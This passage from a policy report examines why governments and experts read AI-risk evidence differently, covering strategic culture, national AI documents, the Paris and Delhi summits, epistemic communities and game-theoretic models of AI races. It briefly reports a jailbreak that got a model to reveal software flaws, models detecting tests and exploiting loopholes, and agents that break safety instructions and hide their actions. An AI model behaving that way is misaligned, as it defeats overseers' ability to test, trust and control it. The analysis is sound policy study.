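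So far, the evidence is somewhat stronger that AI risk isn't following climate change into a partisan split. The gap between the parties on whether AI could destroy humanity was 10 points in September 2026, compared with about 35 on global warming in 2008, although the questions aren't equivalent. Most Republican voters still want safety to come first, and no vote in Congress has divided the parties over catastrophic risk. But opinion has been sorting by party since 2023, and climate opinion took about a decade to divide. A change of president would be a good test. If Democrats' fear of AI fell and Republicans' rose as soon as a Democrat took office, much of the present gap would turn out to have been about Trump.

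## Do governments read the same evidence differently?

Government officials can read the same test results and incident reports as everyone else, and they also disagree about what is dangerous. One possible reason is strategic culture, a state's lasting assumptions about threats, force and technology, which shape how its officials interpret events. If this explanation is right, two governments could receive identical evidence about AI and sincerely see different dangers in it. But governments also have rivals to beat and industries to protect, and these interests alone could produce the same differences.

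### An idea from the nuclear arms race

In the 1970s, some American strategists hoped a nuclear war could stay limited if both sides held back in their choice of targets and weapons. Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, argued that this plan depended on Soviet leaders thinking like Americans. Soviet strategic thought had developed differently, and its deeply rooted beliefs conflicted with the American doctrine, so Soviet leaders might not show the restraint the plan required.

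Snyder qualified this explanation, warning that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs can slowly change, and that the pressures of a real crisis might matter as much as doctrine. He subtitled his later essay *The Concept of Strategic Culture* (1990) "Caveat Emptor" ("let the buyer beware").

Scholars still disagree about whether strategic culture includes the conduct it is supposed to explain. *Strategic culture as context* (Gray, 1999) defines it as the persisting ideas, habits of mind and preferred ways of operating that a community acquires through its own history, and counts what the community does as part of its culture. Iain Johnston, a Harvard scholar of Chinese strategy, objected that nobody could then test whether culture affects conduct. For example, an analyst might claim that Americans resist AI rules because their culture values innovation, and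 then cite that resistance as proof that it does.

Gray replied that separating culture from conduct is like treating a patient's body and mind as if they had nothing to do with each other. He thinks culture helps us understand what people's actions mean, but doesn't cause them in a way we can isolate. For example, culture explains why the British found it so unnatural to fight a huge land war in Europe in 1914–18, but not why they fought it.

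Poore's *What is the context?* (2003) mostly sides with Gray but finds him inconsistent. If culture is everywhere, Gray can't also say that geography sometimes overrides it, because that makes geography a separate cause. Poore answers that people understand even geography and weapons through their culture. This may be true, but it makes Johnston's problem worse, because it leaves nothing outside culture to compare culture with.

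Gray and Johnston disagreed less than this suggests. In *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), his reply to Gray, Johnston wrote that both considered strategic cultures critical to explaining how groups think and act on questions of force. But *Strategic Culture* (Kuznar, 2023), a review of the research, still lists the link between culture and conduct as unresolved.

### What would count as evidence?

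Johnston's approach is more useful for deciding whether culture affects how governments see AI, because it allows for the possibility that it doesn't. A country that leads in AI is about as likely to object to limits on AI if its officials are following their culture as if they are protecting their lead, so its objection does little to show which explanation is right.

Better evidence that culture shapes how governments read evidence would come from two countries with similar industries and similar positions in the race whose officials drew different conclusions from the same test. It would also count if a country's reading stayed the same after a change of government or a change in who was ahead. Analysts would first have to describe the culture from older history, because otherwise they could make any policy fit. Gray thinks "culture" is too grand a word for something that changes within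 a decade, and most governments' policies on advanced AI are too new to show whether they will last that long.

Reading official texts selectively can also lead to poor predictions of what a government will do. In his book *Cultural Realism* (1995), Johnston found two strategic cultures in Chinese military classics and the records of the Ming dynasty. One was a Confucian ideal that treated force as a last resort. The other assumed that conflict was normal and favored attacking when the state was strong enough, and it was a better guide to how Ming rulers dealt with the Mongols.

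### What five governments put first

The most revealing texts are probably those that governments write for their own companies and agencies, rather than for summits. The main US text is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. China's cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), and the European Commission endorsed it. India's technology ministry issued its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025.

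The table compares these documents. The last column also draws on what officials said elsewhere.

| Government | Danger it puts first | Does loss of control appear? | Is delay or haste the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Losing the race for AI dominance | Not as a danger in itself | Delay |
| China | Flaws in models, algorithms and data | Yes, and preventing it is a guiding principle | Both |
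| European Union | For the most powerful models, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, as one of four risks that companies must assess | Mainly haste, with growing worry about delay |
| United Kingdom | Misuse, such as help with biological weapons or hacking | Yes, and the institute tests for it | Both |
| India | Malicious uses, such as deepfakes | Yes, in a list of risks | Mainly delay |

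Four of the five documents mention loss of control, so a government's public optimism is a poor guide to whether its specialists have considered the possibility. But none of them gives a probability, so an official who puts the risk at 0.12% and another who puts it at 20% could both include it in a list.

The American plan discusses some of the same evidence. It acknowledges that developers poorly understand how advanced models work, and it calls for research on controlling AI. But it treats this lack of understanding mainly as a reliability problem, because the armed forces can't depend on a system whose behavior they can't predict. A concerned researcher would take the same ignorance as a reason to fear losing control of the system.

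American officials are also the clearest that delay is dangerous. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, told the Delhi summit in February 2026 that the world must not let AI go the way of nuclear power, a source of abundance that he said people had abandoned for decades. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and leaves developing countries behind. Someone who fears AI could draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power, that serious accidents cause an industry to lose the public's trust. The same history supports caution only for people who think the accidents did more harm than the loss of electricity.

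India's guidelines set out a similar policy, although India is in a much weaker position. One of their principles is "innovation over restraint," which means that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal. Unlike American officials, who worry about losing a lead, Indian officials worry about their country depending on technology that others own.

European officials have become more worried about delaying AI. In January 2025, Britain's government warned in its AI Opportunities Action Plan that the country could fall behind the United States and China. At the Paris summit that February, President Emmanuel Macron called for less red tape while promoting "trustworthy AI," DW reported. In November, the European Commission proposed postponing some of the AI Act's main obligations.

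### Disagreement within China

Chinese leaders usually present safety and speed as compatible. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety as a way to go faster, saying that drivers can't "step on the accelerator with confidence" unless the brakes work. In April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brings both "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks. In August, China's cabinet set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar technology by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

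The standards committee's framework has a more alarmed tone, describing a possible future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. A reader might conclude from this passage alone that Beijing agrees with people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, or from the adoption targets alone that it isn't worried at all.

Opinions vary widely outside government. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction, and that nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. A few months earlier, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, had rejected calls to pause AI development, arguing that "not developing is the greatest insecurity." Zhou's position is closer to Kratsios's than to Zeng's.

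At the Paris summit, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, regretted that relations between China and the United States were getting worse just as the science was advancing, because this made it harder to manage the risks together. She and other Chinese experts also presented a new body to represent China in international work on AI safety. Its name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, gives equal weight to safety and development.

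If people with the same national history disagree this much, a single national culture probably doesn't determine how they read the evidence. Johnston thinks any society probably has several strategic cultures, according to a summary of one of his talks published by the research firm NSI. Snyder worried that Americans would assume their opponents thought as they did, but Johnston (2023) worries that people now exaggerate how differently the other side thinks, a mistake he calls "maximum difference imaging." He considers Americans and Chinese especially prone to it. Many Chinese see Americans as bent on domination and themselves as naturally peaceful, while many Americans see the Chinese as masters of long-term deception. An American official who holds this stereotype may dismiss Zeng's warning as a trick, even though many American researchers say much the same thing.

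### The Paris and Delhi summits

Before each of two summits, government delegates could read a new edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about a hundred experts reviewed the research on AI's risks. At each summit, all the governments had the same text to accept or refuse.

China, India and the EU endorsed the Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The United States and Britain did not, "apparently for contrary reasons," according to the Law Gazette. British officials wanted the statement to go further. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote in a letter to a fellow peer that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with harder questions of national security.

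The United States gave no official reason, but Reuters quoted Vice President JD Vance telling the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. According to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he also accused hostile foreign governments of using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and promised to block them. DW reports that he warned countries that cheap technology from authoritarian states would chain them to a master. American officials therefore saw a danger in hostile governments controlling AI, but paid much less attention to the risk that nobody could control it.

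The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI, but the signatures split governments into two groups, with China and the EU on one side and the United States and Britain on the other. The British explanation shows that this split is not evidence that Beijing and Brussels read the risk the same way, or that Washington and London did.

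A year later in Delhi, the United States, Britain, China, India and the EU seemed to agree when they all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". The declaration is mostly about access, skills, economic growth and energy, and it describes its initiatives as voluntary. Its section on secure and trusted AI recognizes the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and suitable policies, but doesn't name any particular danger. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, so it reveals little about what any of them considers a threat.

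The declaration also did not record what delegates concluded from the evidence at the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a nearly identical draft, dated eight days before the declaration's opening date. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU members had likewise approved the Paris statement four days before that summit opened. China endorsed the Delhi text, although Time reported that it was almost absent from the meeting, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. At the same summit, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

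Britain's decision is the hardest to explain by its official reason. A government that refused the Paris statement because it was vague about governance and national security should have liked the Delhi text even less. The BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in Paris. Britain took the same side as the United States both times, as we would expect if it wanted to stay close to its main ally. This motive is unproven, but it fits both decisions better than the official reason does.

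The companies' commitments in Delhi also moved away from catastrophic risk. The first was about evidence of AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

### One jailbreak, two readings

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same technical finding. Anthropic had released two models built on similar technology: Fable 5, which was available to the public with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners. Three days after the release, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export control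 to target specific AI models. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to comply.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak involved asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws, which also revealed the flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. In effect, Anthropic treated the finding as little or no evidence that Fable was more dangerous than other models on the market.

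Officials seem to have judged the company as well as the jailbreak. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust. Someone who doubts that a company will fix flaws quickly has reason to worry more about even a small one. The two sides could therefore have agreed on every technical detail and still disagreed about the danger.

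The order treated AI's abilities as something to keep from foreigners. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to a preview of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. If the US government had worried only that criminals might exploit the flaw, it would have had little reason to treat American and foreign criminals differently, or to cut off an allied agency that defends against hackers.

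The limits of American law explain this more simply than a distinctively American reading of the evidence does. The Commerce Department already had the power to impose export controls, but no statute gave the government a general procedure for blocking an unsafe model. Anthropic itself said it wanted such a procedure. Axios reported that when the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 later that month, the company restricted it to a small set of approved customers. The request suggests that officials were using whatever tools they had.

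The department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic promised to search its models for security risks and deal with any it found, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had approved Fable to "strengthen America's leadership in AI." So an administration that usually treats delay as the danger had delayed one of its country's leading products. It then justified both the concern and the release in terms of national advantage.

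### Culture or circumstances?

A country's position in the AI race explains much of the difference between governments without reference to culture. The United States leads, so it could lose the most from binding global rules. China is close behind and objects to arrangements that would exclude it. India wants access to technology that others developed. But position doesn't fully determine policy, because a leader could also favor a freeze that preserved its lead. American officials must have some further reason for rejecting a freeze, such as doubting that China would comply.

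Economic interest could also explain much of the same evidence, because a government that wants to promote its country's AI abroad has good reason to dislike warnings about it. Kratsios said in Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and that more than three-quarters of the users of leading American AI platforms lived abroad. He then announced government programs to help other countries buy American AI.

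Domestic institutions may explain why the EU and Britain differ even though both trail the two leaders. The European Commission's greatest power is making rules for a large market, so it turned concern about advanced AI into legal duties. Britain built an institute that tests models, so its reports concentrate on what testers can measure. These differences could persist for decades and look cultural, even if officials in both places held the same beliefs about AI.

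The change of government in Washington is the biggest problem for a cultural explanation. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. His order defined these to include models that could evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three weeks later Vance dismissed talk of safety in Paris. American history hadn't changed in the meantime, and AI had become more capable. By Gray's own standard, a reading of the evidence that officials can reverse in fifteen months shouldn't be called culture.

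Defenders of the theory can reply that the aim stayed the same. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. Biden signed a memorandum on American leadership in AI two years later, and the Trump administration called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in its AI Action Plan. On this view, the goal comes from culture, and each president chooses how to pursue it. Biden's officials restricted exports of AI technology even to partners such as India, while Trump's officials repealed those limits and want the world to use American systems.

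Both administrations wanted to preserve American leadership, but this is weak evidence of culture's influence, because almost any country in first place would want to stay there. Knowing that aim also would not have been enough to predict how officials would respond to a warning of catastrophic risk, since one administration treated safety tests as a support for American leadership and the next treated safety rules as a threat to it.

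A change in which country leads in AI would show more clearly than another election whether governments' attitudes depend on their position or their culture. If China moved ahead and its officials began to reject global rules while Americans asked for them, position would be the better explanation. If each government kept its present view after gaining or losing the lead, the case for culture would be much stronger than it is now.

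## Can an expert community give governments a shared view?

Officials who distrust a rival government may still trust scientists, and scientists in both countries may agree with one another. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on this subject, argues that such experts can change what a government believes is in its own interest. If several governments listen to experts who share a view, their policies may come to match even while they remain rivals.

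### What the experts have to share

Haas calls a network of this kind an epistemic community. Its members are recognized experts who have four things in common. They share values, so they agree on what they are trying to protect. They share beliefs about what causes a problem and which policies would help. They use the same tests to decide whether a claim is well supported. And they apply their knowledge to a common set of practical problems for the public good.

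Most groups that lobby governments don't meet all these requirements. In the dispute over whaling, Haas separates the cetologists, who study whales, from the managers of the whaling industry and from environmental campaigners. He would expect the cetologists to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. A whole profession, such as economics, doesn't qualify either, because its members may share methods without sharing values, but a group within it, such as the Keynesians, may form an epistemic community.

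### How advice can change a national interest

Experts have the most influence when officials are unsure what is in their country's interest. For example, a government might think it should protect the companies that make a refrigerator chemical. Atmospheric scientists then explain that the chemical destroys the ozone layer, which blocks harmful radiation, and that emissions from any country damage the layer for everyone. The government still wants to protect its people, but it now has a reason to seek a treaty.

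Haas thinks officials often need a crisis before they look for this kind of help. Once they do, the experts may take jobs in ministries and international organizations, where their ideas can outlast the crisis.

In his account, governments need to know how a process works and what is likely to follow from each policy, rather than the probability of a single event. AI experts could therefore influence governments without agreeing on P(doom), as long as they agreed on how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it.

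Leaders sometimes consult experts to gain support for a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to share the blame with if it fails. They may also use expert statistics to justify waiting. Haas argues that experts brought in for these reasons sometimes move policy further than the leaders intended.

### The nuclear arms control experts

The closest precedent for AI is probably the group of Americans who developed the theory of nuclear arms control. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces their influence on the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet defenses against ballistic missiles. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders relied on theories and models instead of experience.

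Much of the theory came from physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories and from economists at RAND, a research organization set up for the US Air Force. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy bombers and missiles on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that both sides would be safer if neither could gain by striking first.

This led to the surprising conclusion that defending your own cities can make war more likely. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 of the other side's. The remaining 20 could still devastate the attacker, so neither side attacks. Then one side builds a defense that can stop 20 missiles. The defense couldn't stop a full attack, but it could stop the 20 missiles that survived a first strike. In a crisis, the side with the defense might be tempted to attack, and its rival might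 fire first for fear of losing its missiles.

The experts then gained access to government. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower created a science advisory committee at the White House. One member, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of a study of how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. The study had convinced him that no defense could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961.

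American officials eventually based negotiations on the experts' ideas, although most senior officers found them odd. These ideas seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

Persuading the Soviet Union took longer. Scientists from both countries met at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. At official talks the following year, Western delegates often expected to convince the other side by logical argument. As late as 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin told American leaders that he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people. Five years later, his government signed a treaty that limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each.

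Adler describes the arms controllers as several factions with enough common ground to oppose their rivals, who included strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won. They began as a national community. One government adopted their ideas, which then spread to the other. On this account, AI experts could have influence without agreeing worldwide, but they would need a powerful government to choose them over their rivals.

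It is hard to know how much the experts mattered. Missile defenses were expensive and easy to overwhelm, so both governments might have limited them anyway. Kosygin's initial resistance suggests the argument was not obvious to everyone, but it doesn't show what changed Soviet policy. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

### When experts don't prevail

Haas accepts that political power limits what experts can do. He writes that governments tend to decide on political grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions. His journal issue includes a study of the economists who helped plan the international economy after the Second World War. They reached agreement only on matters far from political conflict.

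Even agreement among experts may not give governments a shared view. Haas cites research on pesticides in which the United States responded differently from Britain, and from Canada, to the same scientific evidence. Experts can also agree that cooperation isn't worthwhile. In negotiations over international commodity prices, new research suggested that countries would not gain by acting together, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. A united community of AI experts would not necessarily favor limits on AI, because its members might agree with the skeptics.

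The evidence for the theory has weaknesses. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticizes researchers for concentrating on groups of scientists and on single cases. We can learn little from a single success about how often similar experts fail. In the 1990s, a network of scientists and strategists supported American and Russian programs to reduce nuclear dangers, but many of these programs faltered. According to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, people have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

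### Do AI experts qualify?

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) compared AI experts with the arms controllers and was fairly optimistic. It argued that AI experts had recognized expertise, access to political and business leaders, and some coherent aims, such as making companies and governments take AI's military and social effects seriously. It also acknowledged that they might not be united enough on military AI to match the arms controllers.

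That was before ChatGPT and the public dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction. The table applies Haas's four criteria to the people most concerned about extreme risks and to AI researchers in general.

| Do they share... | Experts concerned about extreme risks | AI researchers as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Values? | Mostly. Preventing an irreversible catastrophe comes first | Partly. Many put present harms or benefits first |
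| Causal beliefs? | Largely. Advanced AI could pursue goals nobody intended and escape control | No. Many expect AI to remain a controllable tool |
| Tests of validity? | Largely. Theory and laboratory demonstrations can justify serious concern | No. Some want evidence from real use or a record of similar cases |
| Policy project? | Partly. They want stronger control over advanced AI but disagree about how | No. Proposals range from a halt to faster development |

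Experts concerned about catastrophic AI risk are divided over policy. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, while Amodei runs a company that is trying to build very powerful AI safely. But the arms controllers also had factions, so this division doesn't disqualify AI experts from giving governments a shared view. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, describes Adler's arms controllers as similar in many ways to the effective altruism community.

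In Haas's terms, AI researchers as a whole look more like a profession than an epistemic community, whose members must share causal beliefs. Interviews analyzed by Koçak and colleagues suggest that AI researchers disagree most about causes and forecasts. Skeptics could also form a rival epistemic community. Narayanan and Kapoor already have a causal theory about how slowly technology spreads, their own standards for judging forecasts, and a set of policies that follow from them.

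### What their joint statements agree on

A text that people on both sides helped write is a better test of shared beliefs than a statement by one side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had contributors from both. Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Narayanan as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both worry about extinction.

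The report describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI would need to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and be deployed somewhere that gave it the opportunity. The report lists relevant abilities, including deception, long-term planning and self-copying, and says that systems at the time showed early signs of them but not enough to cause a loss of control.

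But the report's experts disagree about the future. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and how people will deploy it. These three factors would decide whether control is lost, and the experts agree on their importance.

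This summary is honest, but government officials who want to act can cite the experts who take extinction seriously, while those who want to wait can cite the experts who find it implausible. The contributors also didn't have to endorse every sentence of the report, which carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual writer, including its chair, Yoshua Bengio.

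Governments chose many of the advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) lists a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. China nominated Zeng Yi, who had warned the UN about extinction, while Canada chose its chief science adviser and France its national AI coordinator. The 2026 edition lists China but not the United States among the countries that nominated experts, though many Americans worked on it.

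The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have produced bolder statements. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several "red lines." They wrote that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their makers about these dangers. This is good evidence that Chinese and Western experts can share causal beliefs about extreme risks. It is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because most participants were already worried.

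Another statement, the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, came from a larger meeting that included people from AI companies. Its participants agreed on research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after deployment. It is easier to agree on research priorities than on what the research will find. For example, a skeptic and a concerned researcher could both want better tests for deception, even if only the researcher expects worrying results.

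Haas suggests looking for the members of an epistemic community among the experts whose names keep appearing on delegation lists and background reports. By this method, AI has at least the beginnings of one. Bengio and Yao, for example, both took part in the dialogues and worked on the 2026 report. But the overlap makes several joint statements weaker evidence of wide agreement than they would be if different people had written each one.

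### A broad failure or a narrow success?

If governments listen only when a field is united, Haas's theory predicts that AI experts will have little influence on policy about extinction risk. Each government can find respected experts who support what it already wants to do. The sharp change in American policy between Biden and Trump fits this prediction, since both administrations could draw on many of the same researchers.

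Smaller groups of experts may already agree enough to be useful. People who test AI for help with biological weapons share the causal belief that a model might supply expertise a novice lacks. They also share a test, whether the model gives novices meaningful help, and a policy project, adding safeguards if it might. Companies can act on the test results without settling any argument about superintelligence. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards because tests couldn't rule out such help.

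Experts can still share a belief that is wrong, as the virologists did when they predicted the results of the novices' laboratory trial. But forecasters lowered their risk estimates after seeing the results, as Haas expects of people who share tests of validity.

The testers' success was more modest than the arms controllers'. Governments feared biological weapons long before AI, so the testers didn't have to change how governments saw the national interest. The arms controllers had to convince governments that defending their own people could be dangerous. To have a comparable effect, AI experts would have to persuade a government that a lead in AI could make its country less safe, which would run against much stronger interests.

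The narrow approach also works less well for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. A model that passes may be safe, or it may have behaved well only because it detected the test. Until experts agree on how to tell which is true, even specialists in testing won't fully share a standard for judging whether a result is valid.

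For now, each account fits the evidence on a different question. Experts can guide policy on particular misuse risks, where they agree on a test and governments already fear the outcome. On extinction, they have given governments shared terms for discussing the risk but have not brought them to a shared view of it.

### Experts inside the companies

Many leading AI experts work for the companies that governments would have to regulate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the outside reviewers of the 2026 report, so readers who distrust these companies may distrust the report too.

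Haas notes that corporate atmospheric scientists stuck to their conclusions about the ozone layer even though these went against their company's immediate economic needs. But anyone with the right instruments could measure the atmosphere, whereas university researchers often can't check the private evidence that persuades their colleagues in AI companies.

### Advice that goes out of date

The arms controllers had more than a decade to develop and spread their ideas before the 1972 treaty. AI experts have much less time before their evidence is out of date. The 2026 report, which covers research published before December 2025, said that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. Five months after it appeared, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

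Bengio's team had already begun issuing shorter updates, including one on AI's abilities and risks in October 2025, between the two full editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The United Nations also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts with Bengio as a co-chair. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on July 1, 2026, to inform a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science can't guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Skeptics could accept this warning, because it includes no estimate of how likely such harm is.

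On September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded to the Hugging Face attack with a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel said the immediate lesson was a failure of basic cybersecurity, much as Kapoor and Narayanan had argued. It also raised a concern it called graver, that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It declined to predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat that uncertainty as reassurance.

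Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control were now all present in a real system. Those conditions closely match the three factors in the February report, but the panel defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The agents in July arguably met that definition for a time. They didn't meet the stricter one in the February report, since the attack ended without anyone having to make extreme sacrifices to regain control. Within eight months, two groups chaired or co-chaired by the same scientist had defined the same term differently, so a government could accept one finding and reject the other without contradicting itself.

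The panel released its brief as an advance unedited version. Working this quickly gets advice to governments while they are still deciding how to respond, but it leaves less time to bring in skeptics. A reluctant government would find the advice harder to dismiss if skeptics agreed with it.

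## Does sharing evidence help states and firms cooperate?

Even before experts agree, governments and companies can exchange evidence such as test results, incident reports and assessments of what AI systems might do. Supporters hope this will bring estimates of the risk closer together and lead to cooperation. Many safety measures protect everyone, whoever pays for them, so a government that thinks the risk is small has little reason to contribute. It might contribute more if shared evidence raised its estimate.

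But people can change their beliefs without changing what they do.

### When a higher estimate changes a decision

Suppose a safety measure costs $5 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. For a government that gives the catastrophe a probability of *p*, the expected saving is:

*p* × 0.1 × $1,000 billion = *p* × $100 billion

The government buys the measure only if its expected benefit is more than $5 billion, which requires a credence above 5%. Three governments now see the same alarming test result, and all give it a likelihood ratio of 10.

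| Credence before the result | Credence after | Does the government pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.2% | No, before or after |
| 1% | 9.2% | Only after |
| 20% | 71% | Yes, before and after |

All three governments accepted the evidence and updated correctly, but only one changed its policy. Evidence this strong changes the decision only for those whose initial estimate of the risk is between about 0.5% and 5%. The median skeptic and the median concerned participant in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were both outside this range, but many other people are inside it, including LEAP's median expert, who put the risk by 2050 at 2%.

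Reassuring evidence can change policy too. A result with a likelihood ratio of one-tenth would lower the third government's estimate from 20% to 2.4%, and it would stop paying. If the evidence is sound, this saves money that the government had no good reason to spend. But people who support evidence-sharing because they expect it to make governments more cautious may get the opposite result.

Some evidence suggests that people's views of the danger influence the policies they choose. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a policy game about the first AI to match human abilities. Players who thought falling behind China was a bigger threat than AI's danger to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. But the game doesn't show whether players' views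 of the danger shaped their policy preferences or the reverse, because someone who already wants to outrun China has a reason to play down the danger.

### Why agreeing about the danger may not be enough

Countries can agree exactly about a risk and still do nothing to reduce it. In the example, a single government bore the whole loss. Suppose instead that ten countries would share it equally, and that all ten put the risk at 20%. The $5 billion measure would save them an expected $20 billion in total, or $2 billion each, so they would all gain if each paid $500 million. But each would do best if the other nine paid, and none would buy the measure alone unless it put the risk above 50%.

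Competition also makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January of that year that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a winner-takes-all race, the size of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone doesn't affect whether rivals decide to launch. In a simplified version of the argument, two states are racing to launch a very powerful AI. Whichever state launches it, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, the launcher gains 100 and the other state gets nothing.

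if the state launches: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

if its rival launches: 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Launching is a terrible choice, but it is 80 better than letting the rival launch. If the catastrophe cost 2,000 instead, launching would yield −320 and letting the rival launch would yield −400, so launching would still be 80 better. Evidence that raised both states' estimates of the risk to 71% would shrink this advantage to 29. Tan concludes that smaller disasters won't deter the racers either, whereas some LEAP panelists expected such disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules.

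This argument assumes that the rival will launch regardless of what the state does. If holding back would persuade the rival to hold back too, neither state would gain or lose anything by holding back. At a 5% risk, a state would still expect to gain 45 by launching. At 20% it would expect to lose 120, so it would hold back. Evidence that raised both states' estimates of the risk from 5% to 20% would then stop the race.

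*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think the harm from losing control of AI is small compared with the benefits of winning, both race. If they think the harm is greater, each prefers to pause as long as the other does. If they think it is greater still, both pause whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake.

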